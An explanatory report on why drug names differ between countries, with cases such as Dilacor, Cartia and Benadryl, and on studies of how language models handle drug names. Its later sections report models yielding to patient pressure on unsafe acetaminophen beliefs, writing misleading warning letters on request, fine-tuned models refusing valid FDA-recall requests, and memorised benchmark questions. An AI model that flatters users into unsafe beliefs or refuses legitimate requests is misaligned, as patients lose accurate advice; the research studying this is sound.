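# Drug names across countries and the safety of medication advice from language models

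## How medicines are named and why the names differ between countries

A medicine can have different names in different countries, and the same brand name can refer to unrelated medicines in different countries. Travellers, migrants and people who order medicines over the internet encounter both problems, as do the doctors and pharmacists who treat them. Mix-ups between names have led patients to take the wrong drug, or to take the same drug twice. Many people now also ask about their medication using language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which often have no information about where the user lives. Names differ between countries because separate bodies assign the different kinds of name, and most of these bodies have authority in only one country or region.

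### One medicine and its names

Most medicines have at least three names, as Aronson (2018) shows in *When I Use a Word . . . Adrenaline and epinephrine*. Aronson's example is adrenaline, the drug in the pens that people with severe allergies carry. Its chemical name, (R)-1-(3,4-dihydroxyphenyl)-2-methylaminoethanol, describes the structure of the molecule exactly but is far too cumbersome for a prescription. A generic name is a short public name for the active ingredient, the substance in a medicine that produces its effect. Adrenaline has two generic names, "adrenaline" in Britain and "epinephrine" in the United States. Brand names are the trade names that companies give their own products. Aronson lists three for adrenaline injections in Britain: Emerade, EpiPen and Jext.

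A generic name identifies a substance, while a brand name identifies one company's product, according to WHO's *Protection of INN ensuring patients' safety and intellectual property* (2023). While a drug is under patent, one company sells it under its brand name. After the patent expires, other companies in the United States must use the same generic name but can invent their own brand names, which is why ibuprofen is sold as both Advil and Motrin (Lynch, *Overview of Generic Medications and Medication Naming*, 2025). The American Medical Association's *United States Adopted Names naming guidelines* add that brand names can differ between countries and that one brand name may even cover two different active ingredients.

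### How the WHO assigns a generic name

The World Health Organization (WHO) runs the system meant to give every active ingredient one name worldwide, called the international nonproprietary name (INN). According to WHO's *Guidance on INN*, a 1950 resolution set up the system, and the first list of names came out in 1953.

A company with a new substance applies for a name, usually with some suggestions. WHO staff check these against the naming rules, existing INNs and registered trademarks, then pass them to a group of experts. The experts must all agree on one name, according to WHO's *Selection process of INNs*. WHO then publishes it as a proposed INN, and for four months anyone can object, for instance a company whose trademark looks too similar. WHO cannot recommend the name while an objection stands. If nobody objects, WHO publishes it again as a recommended INN, and after that it normally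 doesn't change. The names in WHO's *INN Proposed List 135* (2026), dated July 2026, were open to objections until 20 November.

The number of INNs proposed each decade has grown. *Disease foci of pharmaceutical research and development* counts 11,453 proposed INNs between 1953 and 2022, with 968 in the first decade and 2,642 in the last. At a single meeting in 2026, experts discussed 292 requests and selected 275 new names, according to WHO's *INN 82nd Executive Summary* (2026). WHO does not give INNs to mixtures, herbal products, or drugs such as morphine and codeine that already had well-established names.

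Most INNs contain a stem, a standard part that marks the drug's class. For example, "-cillin" marks penicillin antibiotics. The American Medical Association uses sildenafil (Viagra) to explain how these names work. The stem "-afil" marks drugs that block an enzyme called PDE5, and "-den-" marks a chemical structure that sildenafil shares with vardenafil. The opening "sil-" has no meaning and only distinguishes the drug from others in its class. WHO asks countries to discourage companies from using stems in brand names, because a reader could mistake the brand for a member of the class.

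The stem convention has exceptions. WHO's *The use of stems in the selection of International Nonproprietary Names* (2013) lists, for each stem, the names that contain it without fitting its definition and the drugs that belong to the class but lack the stem. For example, "calci" marks relatives of vitamin D, but calcitonin, a polypeptide, also contains it. To make names pronounceable in many languages, the handbook also calls for "f" instead of "ph", "t" instead of "th", and "i" instead of "y", and for avoiding "h" and "k" where possible.

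### Why some national generic names still differ

Several countries have their own naming bodies, some older than the INN. National names include British Approved Names, Japanese Accepted Names and United States Adopted Names (USAN). The national bodies now work with WHO to name new drugs. An American name needs the consent of the company, the American naming council and the INN experts, according to the American Medical Association's *Procedure for USAN name selection*, so a new drug seldom ends up with two generic names. WHO describes national names as identical to the INN "with rare exceptions". The American Medical Association goes further, stating that a generic name does not change across national boundaries.

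Some of the most widely used medicines in the world do not go by their International Nonproprietary Name (INN) in every country. The painkiller with the INN paracetamol, the name most countries use, is called acetaminophen in the United States. The drug in the common blue asthma inhaler has the INN salbutamol but is called albuterol in the United States. Generic names were once often coined by shortening the chemical name, and paracetamol and acetaminophen both come from para-acetylaminophenol, with different letters kept.

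Adrenaline is also called epinephrine because of a mistake. In 1897 the American chemist John Jacob Abel prepared an extract of the adrenal gland and named it epinephrin, from the Greek for "upon the kidney". His extract was an inactive derivative. Jokichi Takamine obtained the pure substance in 1901, and the company Parke, Davis sold it under the brand name Adrenalin. Aronson recounts that Americans then adopted "epinephrine" as the generic name, wrongly assuming that Abel's extract and Takamine's were the same substance. WHO later chose "epinephrine" as the INN, so in this case Britain departs from the international name.

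### The European directive of 1992 and what Britain did with it

WHO can recommend a name but cannot make a country use it. In Europe, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 92/27/EEC* (1992) gave the names legal force. It defined the "common name" of a medicine as the INN or, where no INN exists, the usual common name. If a product had an invented name and a single active ingredient, the common name had to follow the invented name on the outer pack. Member states had until 1 January 1993 to comply, and from the start of 1994 they had to refuse new authorisations and renewals for products whose labels did not comply. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) kept the labelling requirement, and a later amendment extended it to products with up to three active substances.

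Even before 1992, a directive in the Official Journal of the European Communities (1983) required the INN after a brand name on single-ingredient products. Hansard (1977) records that the British health minister Roland Moyle told Parliament that regulations required the recommended INN wherever one existed, but British doctors went on writing the British names for another quarter of a century.

In *Change in names of certain medicinal substances*, a letter to health workers in Scotland, Armstrong, Jarvie and colleagues (2004) explained that officials had delayed the switch because they feared it would cause medication errors. By 2003, the professional bodies and the government's advisers on medicines had come to believe that using two sets of names side by side was more dangerous. The letter presents this view as a consensus and gives no count of errors for either risk. The new names took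 effect on 1 December 2003, and prescribers had until 30 June 2004 to adopt them.

About a hundred commonly used substances were on the list. Many of the changes were small and followed WHO spelling rules, such as amoxycillin to amoxicillin and sulphasalazine to sulfasalazine. Others were harder to recognise, such as bendrofluazide to bendroflumethiazide, and a few names were replaced entirely, such as benzhexol, which became trihexyphenidyl. Armstrong and colleagues warned that during the changeover a patient might get the wrong medicine, get the right one twice, or delay taking it because the label looked unfamiliar. Some British names still differed from American ones after the change. Frusemide became furosemide, which is also the American name, but hydroxyurea became hydroxycarbamide in Britain and remained hydroxyurea in the United States.

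Adrenaline and noradrenaline were the two exceptions. Emergency staff used both the British names and the international ones, epinephrine and norepinephrine, so the medicines regulator encouraged manufacturers to print both on packs, and the letter told prescribers to keep using the British ones. The British National Formulary, the standard drug reference in Britain, put both names in its headings for these drugs for about two decades, partly out of concern that readers would confuse epinephrine with ephedrine, a different drug. In May 2026 it went back to using only "adrenaline" and "noradrenaline" in the headings and kept the international names as searchable synonyms, as Pharmaceutical Press announced in *Adrenaline/epinephrine and noradrenaline/norepinephrine name change to adrenaline and noradrenaline* (2026).

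### Who approves brand names

No world body assigns brand names. A company proposes one, and the regulator in each market accepts or rejects it.

In the United States that regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It reviews a prescription drug's name as part of the labelling and can give a provisional answer early, but it accepts the name finally only when it approves the drug, according to the FDA's *Best Practices in Developing Proprietary Names for Human Prescription Drug Products* (2020). Reviewers look for names that resemble existing ones in spelling or sound, contain stems that suggest the wrong class, or mention only some of a product's ingredients. The FDA considers no single test sufficient and decides case by case.

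The European Union has two routes for authorising medicines. Some medicines receive one authorisation for the whole Union through a centralised procedure, and the Name Review Group of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses their names under the EMA's *Guideline on the acceptability of names for human medicinal products*. The guideline's current version took effect on 1 January 2024, according to *What's in a name?* by the law firm CMS. National agencies handle the rest, including many older drugs and generics, so brand names can differ even between neighbouring member states.

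Naming rules vary elsewhere. Global Health NOW's *Why Do Prescription Drugs Have Such Crazy Names?* reports that Brazil's only naming rule until 2017 was that a drug's name could share no more than three letters in a row with another drug's name. In India, according to the same article, four companies sell four different active ingredients under the name Medzole.

Drug regulators such as the FDA have no authority over names in other countries, so strict review at home does not prevent the same name from being used for a different drug abroad. The naming consultants whom Global Health NOW interviewed check a proposed name against drug names in all the countries where the company plans to sell the product. The company therefore has little reason to search the registers of other countries, where a local firm may already be using the name or may adopt it later. Names that predate the modern checks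 also stay in use. This is how Dilacor could be a brand of the heart drug diltiazem in the United States and of digoxin, a different heart drug, in Serbia.

### Medication errors and formularies

A medication error is a preventable event that leads, or could lead, to the wrong use of a medicine or to harm. It can happen when a doctor prescribes, a pharmacist dispenses, a nurse gives a dose or a patient takes one at home. A near miss is an error that somebody catches before it reaches the patient, for example when a pharmacist notices the wrong box at the counter. Some reporting systems also count errors that reached the patient but did no harm as near misses, which makes their counts hard to compare. In a wrong-drug error, a person is prescribed, given or advised about a different drug from the one intended. Taking a double dose of the right drug under two names is a medication error, but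 not a wrong-drug error.

A formulary lists the medicines that a country, an insurer or a hospital uses, often with rules on dose and use. Two countries can use the same name for a drug while their formularies differ on whether it is available or how much a patient should take.

### How a language model answers a question about a medicine

Developers train a language model by having a program predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and adjusting the numbers inside the program after each prediction. The model learns which words tend to follow which. Further training steers it towards useful answers, but it still relies on those patterns. When someone asks about a brand name, the model generates a reply from the patterns without looking anything up. If most of the text about that name came from one country, the most likely reply describes that country's product,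 wherever the user is. With retrieval, another program first looks up documents or records, such as an official product leaflet, and gives them to the model with the question. The reply can then draw on a current record, but it will still be wrong if the record is for the wrong locale. The locale is the country whose products and rules apply to the question. The language of the question is a poor guide to it, since an English speaker may be holding a box from a Serbian pharmacy. A model can also depart from the record it is given.

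### How names and drugs can be related

*Look-Alike, Sound-Alike Medication Names*, published by the WHO Collaborating Centre for Patient Safety Solutions in May 2007, described confusing drug names as one of the most common causes of medication error, a judgement based on expert opinion. It distinguished the relations in the table below, which include shared brand names and look-alike, sound-alike (LASA) names. A shared brand name is used in different countries for products with different active ingredients. LASA names belong to different medicines but are similar enough in writing or speech for people to confuse them.

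| Relation | Example | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several names for one drug | Adrenaline and epinephrine; ibuprofen as Advil and as Motrin | A patient takes the same drug twice, or goes without it because the name is unfamiliar |
| One name for several drugs | Dilacor: diltiazem in the United States, digoxin in Serbia | A pharmacist abroad reads the name correctly and hands over a different drug |
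| Similar names for different drugs | Losec (omeprazole, for stomach acid) and Lasix (furosemide, which removes excess fluid) | Someone misreads, mishears or mistypes the name |

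## One drug with several names

A person who does not realise that two names mean the same drug can take it twice while following both labels. British packs of paracetamol warn the buyer not to take anything else containing paracetamol, but a Canadian who knows the drug only as acetaminophen would not know that the warning applies to acetaminophen. Some cold remedies also contain paracetamol but do not mention it in their brand names.

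### How a traveller takes a double dose

SafeMedicationUse's *Travellers*, a newsletter from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices Canada, describes a cruise passenger who received Lemsip Max Cold and Flu. The product contains a decongestant and 1,000 mg of paracetamol, much more than similar North American products typically contain. The passenger did not know that paracetamol was acetaminophen, the active ingredient in Tylenol. The newsletter warns that an overdose can cause serious liver damage or death, but it does not report that this passenger took a second product or came to harm.

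Suppose the passenger had also packed acetaminophen tablets. The usual maximum for a healthy adult is 4,000 mg in 24 hours. In the example below, the passenger stays within that limit for each name, counted separately.

| Taken in 24 hours | Name on the pack | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four doses of Lemsip Max | Paracetamol | 4 × 1,000 mg = 4,000 mg |
| Eight 500 mg tablets from home | Acetaminophen | 8 × 500 mg = 4,000 mg |
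| Total | One drug | 8,000 mg |

That is twice the maximum. Even one pair of tablets on top of the four doses of Lemsip would bring the total to 5,000 mg. To answer a question about taking Tylenol with Lemsip, a language model has to link each brand to its ingredients, treat paracetamol and acetaminophen as the same drug, and add up the amounts. A model that treats them as different drugs could check for an interaction, find none and approve the combination.

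### Aspirin in Germany and the United States

"Aspirin" is a brand name in some countries and a generic name in others. In Germany, Aspirin is a Bayer brand, and the generic name is Acetylsalicylsäure (acetylsalicylic acid). In the United States, acetylsalicylic acid is called aspirin whichever company makes it. According to Krug and Seifert (2026), in *Analysis of the use of trade names versus active ingredient names*, several countries confiscated the brand name during the First World War, and the United States is among those where it is no longer protected.

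Krug and Seifert examined 345 articles published between 2014 and 2023 by the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a German daily. They counted 470 uses of "Aspirin" and 45 of the generic name, acetylsalicylic acid, and 307 of the articles used only the brand name. Yet Bayer's product made up only 0.89% of the daily doses of the drug prescribed under Germany's statutory health insurance in 2022, so the familiar name was missing from nearly all prescribed boxes. The figure excludes sales without a prescription, where Aspirin may have a much larger share. Krug and Seifert warn that a patient whose medication plan lists only a trade name may add another product with the same ingredient and exceed the daily maximum, but they did not count how often this happens.

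A drug name can also change meaning in translation. In the United States, "aspirin" refers to any manufacturer's acetylsalicylic acid, but in Germany it is Bayer's brand name. If the German translation of an American leaflet keeps the word, a reader with a box of generic acetylsalicylic acid might not recognise it as the recommended drug.

Some drugs have many more names than this. *Normalization of drug and therapeutic concepts with Thera-Py* gives the example of imatinib, a leukaemia drug that Novartis first marketed as Gleevec in the United States and Glivec in the European Union. It lists eleven other brand names, including Celonib, Enliven and Veenat. A drug dictionary is a maintained database that links product names like these to active ingredients, and sometimes to countries.

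### RABBITS: the same exam questions with brand names

In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (June 2024), Gallifant, Chen and colleagues used a test called RABBITS to check whether a model that answers a medical exam question correctly still does so when the drug appears under its brand name. A doctor who knows that Advil is ibuprofen should score the same either way. The models tested are now several generations old, so the scores are best read as a record of how older models performed.

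The questions came from MedQA and MedMCQA, two collections of multiple-choice medical exam questions. The researchers took the drug names from RxNorm, an American drug dictionary, where they found 2,271 generic names linked to 6,961 brands. Simply searching and replacing would have ruined many questions, because some brand names are also ordinary words, such as "Today" and "Perform", and others belong to veterinary products, to combinations of drugs, or to ointments when the question is about an injection. A physician chose one brand for each generic name, which left 525 pairs. Two physicians then removed questions that the swap had made ambiguous or inconsistent.

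This left 378 questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA. Exam writers overwhelmingly use generic names, so 1,442 replacements changed a generic name to a brand name and only 29 did the reverse. The reported results therefore cover only the change from generic to brand. The table gives the average of the two sets for six of the 23 models.

| Model | Original questions | With brand names | Change in points |
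| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 87.4% | −2.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.1% | 81.6% | −4.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.6% | 69.7% | −6.9 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 65.4% | 56.9% | −8.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97.3% | 96.9% | −0.4 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 69.4% | 73.4% | +4.1 |

Gallifant and colleagues summarise the result as a consistent drop of 1 to 10%, with an average of 4%. In the detailed scores, however, Gemini 1 Pro and the very small Phi-1.5 improved, and Command R+ fell by 12 points on MedMCQA alone. GPT-4o's drop amounts to about 21 questions out of 726.

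Some of the commercial models' scores also look strange. GPT-3.5 Turbo beat the newer and stronger GPT-4 by five points, and Gemini 1.5 Flash beat the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro by almost ten. These results are a reason not to rely on any single model's score. The overall pattern is more convincing, because the scores of 21 of the 23 models changed in the same direction.

When the researchers asked the models directly, in multiple-choice form, which brand went with which generic name, the larger open models and the commercial ones scored over 97%.

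### Leaked questions or unfamiliar names?

Exam questions circulate on the web, so a model's training data may include test questions and their answers. Gallifant and colleagues searched Dolma, a public training collection of 3.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), for short runs of text from each question. By their measure, 99.2% of the MedQA test set and 34.1% of the MedMCQA test set had leaked into it. They concluded that high exam scores may come more from memorization than from reasoning.

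The questions clearly leaked, but how the leak relates to the drop in scores is unclear. MedQA, where nearly everything had leaked, showed the smaller drops. Gallifant and colleagues think the leak explains this too, presumably because a model that has seen a whole question can still recognise it from the other words after one name changes. They point to OLMo, a small model trained only on Dolma, whose score didn't fall on MedQA but fell three points on MedMCQA. But OLMo scored only 31% on MedQA, where guessing among four options gives 25%, so its score had little room to fall.

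Models that other developers had trained further for medicine provide better support for the memory explanation. One version of Llama 3 8B scored 85% on the original questions and 70% on the swapped ones, while the unmodified model scored 60% and 53%. The gain from medical training fell from 25 percentage points to 17 when the names changed, as one would expect if the training had fitted the model to the wording of the exams.

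A simpler explanation, which could also be true, is that brand names appear much less often than generic names in training data. In Dolma, the median generic name in the study appears 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times, a ratio of nearly 200 to 1. In the Pile, another public collection, the medians are 28,074 and 19. Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so these collections are only stand-ins for what GPT-4o or Claude was trained on.

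*Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models* offers some support for this second explanation. It tested two small classifiers that spot misspelled drug names. On names from RxNorm, one was slightly less accurate with brand names than with generic names, and the other showed no clear difference. On a second set of names outside the training vocabulary, the odds of a correct answer for a brand name were about half those for a generic name in one classifier and about a third in the other. Both classifiers are specialised, so the result may not carry over to chatbots.

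RABBITS cannot separate the two explanations, which have different consequences for patients. If the drop comes mostly from memorised exams, it is weak evidence about ordinary questions, which no model has memorised. If it comes from rare names, it affects anyone who asks about a medicine by the name on the box. People outside the United States could then get worse answers than RABBITS suggests, because its brand names came from an American dictionary and many foreign brands must be even rarer in English text.

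Researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o on 367 generic names and 2,516 brand names of cancer drugs. GPT-4o found the matching name about 95% of the time in one direction and 97% in the other. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo was more likely to associate brand names than generic names with effectiveness and a lack of side effects. All three models detected fewer than 26% of the drug interactions in 1,000 invented patient cases. Detection did not differ significantly between brand and generic names, but scores this low leave little room for a difference to appear.

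Nobody appears to have published a rerun of RABBITS on models from 2025 or 2026, so the size of the drop in current models is unknown. It may be much smaller.

### Asking a model to treat one drug as two

RABBITS changed only the drug names in questions that were otherwise sound. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), many of whom had worked on RABBITS, tested requests that make sense only if two names for the same drug stand for different drugs. They give the example of a patient who does not know that Tylenol is acetaminophen and asks why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. A model that supplies reasons confirms the mistake, and the patient may then think of the two as separate options.

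The researchers used that question only as an illustration. In the experiment, they asked the models to write a persuasive letter telling people that a brand-name drug had new side effects and to take the generic instead. They used 50 pairs of names from five bands of frequency in training text, to cover both common and rarer drugs. Their earlier work had shown that all five models could match such names almost perfectly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the replies and agreed with human graders on 98% of a sample of 50.

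GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the letter for all 50 pairs. Llama 3 8B did so for 47. Llama 3 70B rejected the most requests, but still only 21 of the 50.

The researchers then added two instructions to the prompt. The first told the model that it was allowed to reject the request. With this alone, GPT-4o rejected 31 requests and GPT-4 rejected 32, while the Llama models hardly changed. The second told the model to recall how the brand and generic names were related before answering. With both, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each rejected 47 of 50 requests (94%) and correctly explained that the two names meant the same drug. Llama 3 70B rejected 46 and GPT-4o-mini 31. Llama 3 8B also began to refuse, but in 33 cases it refused without giving the right reason, which would not help a patient who was confused about the names.

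There are two fair objections to using the letter as a test. A brand-name product can have a problem that its generic equivalent lacks, such as a contaminated batch, so a warning about one manufacturer's product is not always absurd. A model might also write the letter as requested without endorsing its claim. The Tylenol illustration avoids both problems, and a test built on such questions would be closer to what patients ask. Still, the letter would mislead anyone who received it, and the request gave the models no reason to believe in the new side effects.

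### What fine-tuning gained and what it cost

Chen and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. They collected good refusals from three larger or comparable models for the 50 pairs in both directions, for 300 examples in total. They trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B on these examples and tested them on cancer drugs that were not in the training set.

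GPT-4o-mini went from rejecting 12 of 100 requests to rejecting all 100, and it gave the correct reason in 79 cases. Llama 3 8B went from 30 rejections to 99, with the correct reason in 70. The behavior extended to non-medical pairs, such as writers and their pseudonyms. Scores on ten general and medical benchmarks hardly changed.

The two models also refused some reasonable requests. The researchers tested them on 20, ten based on real FDA safety recalls and the rest on cancelled events and government announcements. The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini refused 5 and Llama 3 8B refused 8. Chen and colleagues regard this as a successful balance because the refusals included an explanation that the request might be unrealistic. That judgment seems generous, since refusing a quarter or more of valid requests would be a serious fault in a tool that people use to ask about recalls. However, 20 cases are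 too few to give a reliable rate.

### Why a model can match two names and still treat them as different drugs

In a matching question, the model sees one name and has to supply the other. Training text contains many phrases like "acetaminophen (Tylenol)", so the right answer is an easy continuation. The request for a warning letter doesn't prompt the model to connect the names, and the most likely continuation is the letter itself. To refuse, the model has to make the connection unprompted and then give it more weight than the instruction. Developers also train models to be helpful, which usually means doing what the user asks. Chen and colleagues mainly blame this training.

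The results suggest that the failure has two parts. Permission to refuse gave GPT-4 no information about drugs, yet it raised the number of rejections from 0 to 32. For those pairs, the model already had the information it needed but went along with the user by default. The reminder to recall the names raised the number further, to 47, so in other cases the model had the information but had not used it. Even with the reminder, the smaller models often failed to produce a correct explanation.

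The fine-tuning results support the same conclusion. The 300 examples contained no facts about the cancer drugs in the later test, so the models must have learned those names earlier. But the models might also have learned a cruder rule from the examples, which was to refuse any letter urging people to switch from one thing to another. Their refusals of valid requests, and their rejections without a correct reason, suggest that they applied this rule at least some of the time.

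Newer models still show sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) tested 20 model configurations in scripted five-turn conversations, in which a patient pressed the model increasingly hard to accept an unsafe belief. One of the 60 topics was combining products that all contain acetaminophen. Across all topics, models agreed with the unsafe belief in 5.9% of first replies and 75.7% of fifth replies. GPT-5.4-Mini had the lowest rate, 21.9% over all five turns.

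One conversation in *MedPRESS* resembles the traveller's case. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave safe advice about duplicate acetaminophen products for three turns. It then gave in when the user cited outside evidence and demanded agreement, despite instructions not to be sycophantic. Since the model started with the safe answer, this was not a failure to recognise the drug.

Joy and Farhan did not test the most expensive commercial models. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) tested some of them with questions about ten patient records at five levels of pressure. Larger models gave in to the pressure much less often, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 still did occasionally. Neither test repeats the letter experiment, so it is still unknown how often a current model would write the letter.

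### Brand names in answers to patients

The name a model uses for a drug in its answer depends on who seems to be asking. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) wrote each of 19 mental health cases in three versions, with a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a relative, or the patient writing in the first person. They sent these to 41 models and searched the 35,055 answers for three drugs and their best-known brand names.

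The first three columns of figures below show how often the brand name appeared, with or without the generic name, among answers that mentioned the drug. The last column shows how often patients got only the brand name.

| Drug and brand | To clinicians | To caregivers | To patients | Brand name alone, to patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sertraline (Zoloft) | 16.5% | 29.2% | 35.3% | 2% |
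| Aripiprazole (Abilify) | 13.4% | 31.1% | 36.7% | 1% |
| Lisdexamfetamine (Vyvanse) | 67.1% | 84.8% | 85.0% | 33% |

The brand name for sertraline, an antidepressant, appeared about twice as often in answers to patients as in answers to clinicians. The generic name usually appeared with it, which helps readers who know only one name connect the two. Lisdexamfetamine, a stimulant, is the worrying case because a third of the answers to patients that mentioned it used only the brand name, "Vyvanse".

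Flathers and colleagues cannot tell whether models learned this pattern from marketing or from the everyday language people use with patients. Their patient versions were also full of slang and spelling mistakes, so the style of the message may have mattered as much as the writer's role. The sample of three psychiatric drugs is also small.

The habit matters more for readers outside the United States, because the brands in the audit are the ones Americans know. The researchers used American accounts, wrote in American English and named no country. The FDA appeared in 19.9% of the answers, and each other national medicines regulator appeared in fewer than 0.1%. Someone in another country who writes in English without saying where they live could easily get the same American answer, though the audit did not test this.

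Lisdexamfetamine is sold as Vyvanse in the United States and as Elvanse in Britain. If a language model's answer to a British patient uses only the name "Vyvanse", the patient may not find that name in a British pharmacy or leaflet. Someone already taking Elvanse could think Vyvanse is a different drug and ask their doctor about adding it, and someone with capsules left over from a stay in the United States could take both. If the answer included the name "lisdexamfetamine", the patient could check it against the box.

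Using only generic names would not suit everyone either. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025), a study of Chinese medicines, describes the opposite mismatch, in which models tend to base their recommendations on standard or ingredient names while patients are more likely to see brand names. A patient who knows a medicine only by its brand needs both names. Even the generic name may need a local equivalent. For example, a Canadian who reads "paracetamol" on a packet of Lemsip may know the drug only as acetaminophen.

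## One brand name for different drugs

A familiar name on the wrong drug gives a patient no reason to ask about it, unlike an unfamiliar name on a familiar drug. Even a patient who reads the label carefully can miss the mistake.

### The Dilacor case

The best-known case comes from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit that collects reports of medication errors. Its account in Pharmacy Times' *Travel Alert* describes a man who took 120 mg a day of Dilacor XR, an extended-release form of diltiazem, for high blood pressure. He ran out while travelling in Serbia, where Dilacor is a brand of digoxin, a drug for heart failure and abnormal heart rhythms. A Serbian pharmacist filled the prescription with 0.25 mg digoxin tablets.

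The man did not notice that the strength had changed from 120 mg to 0.25 mg. He felt his blood pressure medicine was not working, so he took extra, two or three tablets a day, and kept this up for three days after returning to the United States. By the third day he had nausea, vomiting, headaches and chest pain that got worse with exertion. He went to an emergency department, and the hospital admitted him and gave him Digibind, an antidote that binds digoxin.

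The FDA called the poisoning life-threatening and noted that patients on digoxin need blood tests to keep the amount in the body safe. ISMP's version for patients, *Drug brand name may not have same ingredient in another country*, mentions only one extra tablet a day, but the accounts otherwise agree. Either way, the patient took at least twice the standard daily dose of digoxin, which is 0.25 mg according to the price list of Serbia's state health insurer, RFZO (2025). The same list shows that Dilacor was still a brand of digoxin in Serbia in July 2025.

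The pharmacist matched the name on the prescription to the name on the box, which is normally the right check. The generic name would have shown that the drugs were different, and the reason for the prescription might have too, since digoxin is not used to treat high blood pressure. ISMP therefore advises travellers to carry a list of the brand and generic names of their medicines, and to tell the pharmacist what each one is for.

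### Cartia and the wrong country's reference entry

The name Cartia caused a near miss in an American hospital. According to Pharmacy Times, a medical team was looking for the cause of a patient's bleeding in the digestive tract. The patient had apparently been taking "Cartia", so the team asked a pharmacy student to find out what it was. Several websites and Micromedex, a professional drug reference, described it as a coated 100 mg aspirin tablet. Aspirin can cause this kind of bleeding, so the team decided to stop the drug. Then it emerged that the patient was taking Cartia XT, an American brand of diltiazem, for high blood pressure and angina (chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart).

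The student's answer was correct for Australia and New Zealand. Aspen Pharma's *Cartia* page describes the Australian product as low-dose aspirin. The answer would also have been correct for Israel, where a notice from Padagis (2024) to doctors and pharmacists lists Cartia's active ingredient as 100 mg of acetylsalicylic acid (aspirin). The American prescribing information, reproduced in PrescriberPoint's *Get your patient on Cartia xt*, lists diltiazem as the active ingredient.

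The error was in the information about the drug, not in the dispensing. It was convincing because aspirin would have explained the bleeding so well. A chatbot asked "Could Cartia be causing this?" would make the same mistake, for the same reason, if it assumed the Australian meaning.

ISMP also saw a risk for people who buy medication online. One website offered 28 tablets of the aspirin product for $1.94 without a prescription. Someone on Cartia XT who mistook these for a cheap supply of their drug would take aspirin instead of diltiazem.

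### Flomax and Benadryl

In the United States, Flomax is tamsulosin, a drug for an enlarged prostate, but in Italy it is morniflumate, an anti-inflammatory. The FDA used the pair as an example in 2006 (Pharmacy Times, 2006), and the Italian patient leaflet, Chiesi's *Foglio illustrativo* (2023), still names morniflumate. In Turkey, Flomax is tamsulosin, according to the Turkish regulator's leaflet, TİTCK's *Kullanma Talimatı*. An American with a Flomax prescription could therefore get the right drug in Turkey but the wrong one in Italy.

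A user who writes "I'm in Italy and I have Flomax" has still not identified the drug. Chiesi also sells a mouthwash and throat spray in Italy called Flomax Gola ("throat"), and its *Foglio illustrativo* (2024) lists the ingredient as flurbiprofen, a different anti-inflammatory.

Benadryl, an allergy brand sold without a prescription, has the same problem in Britain. British Benadryl contains either 8 mg of acrivastine per capsule (emc, *Benadryl Allergy Relief (GSL)*) or 10 mg of cetirizine per tablet (emc, *Benadryl Allergy One A Day 10mg Tablets*). In the United States and Canada, the familiar Benadryl is diphenhydramine. In *Not all Benadryl are the same*, Wong (2015) warned fellow doctors in British Columbia that Canadians can take the diphenhydramine product up to four times a day, while the cetirizine product in London is for once a day. Someone who followed the Canadian schedule with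 the British tablets could take up to 40 mg of cetirizine a day instead of 10 mg.

The drugs also differ in how sleepy they make people. The NHS pages *About diphenhydramine* and *About acrivastine* class diphenhydramine as a drowsy antihistamine and acrivastine as a non-drowsy one, although acrivastine still makes some people sleepy. A British visitor to the United States expecting the British Benadryl could take the American one and then drive without expecting to feel drowsy. All three drugs relieve allergies, so the visitor might never suspect a mix-up.

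Diphenhydramine is also sold in Britain, under names such as Nytol Original and Boots Sleepeaze. A British visitor to the United States who took Nytol Original from home at bedtime and American Benadryl for hay fever would be taking diphenhydramine twice. This mistake could arise both because Benadryl is a different drug in Britain and because diphenhydramine has several brand names.

### How many names do countries share?

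In January 2006 the FDA published a comparison of American brand names with those in 28 other industrialised countries. In a commercial database of products on the market in 2003, it found 18 foreign products that had the same brand name as an American product but a different active ingredient. These products used 15 American names between them, and the table lists six of those names.

| Brand name | In the United States | Elsewhere |
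| --- | --- | --- |
| Dilacor | Diltiazem (heart conditions) | Digoxin in Serbia, verapamil in Brazil, barnidipine in Argentina |
| Norpramin | Desipramine (depression) | Omeprazole (ulcers) in Spain |
| Urex | Methenamine (urinary infections) | Furosemide (a water pill) in Australia |
| Rubex | Doxorubicin (cancer) | Vitamin C in Ireland |
| Aldactone | Spironolactone (a water pill) | Potassium canrenoate (also a water pill) in Austria, Germany and two other countries |
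| Hexalen | Altretamine (ovarian cancer) | Hexetidine (an antiseptic mouthwash) in Greece |

The risk varies considerably within the list. The FDA considered a mix-up relatively unlikely for Hexalen and three other names because the products come in different forms. The two versions of Aldactone treat the same condition but differ in dose and side effects.

The FDA also found 105 American brand names that closely resembled foreign names for different drugs, such as Ambien and the British Amyben. A program ranked pairs of names by how similar they sounded, and FDA staff then narrowed the list. This search could have missed names that look alike in handwriting but sound different.

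The comparison covered only single-ingredient prescription products, excluding controlled drugs and those available only in hospitals. It therefore left out Benadryl and the sleep aid Sominex, which the FDA mentioned separately because it contained diphenhydramine in the United States and promethazine in Britain. It also left out combinations such as Entex LA. At the time of ISMP's travel alert, the American and Canadian versions of Entex LA shared one ingredient but contained different decongestants, and the instructions for both were to take one every 12 hours.

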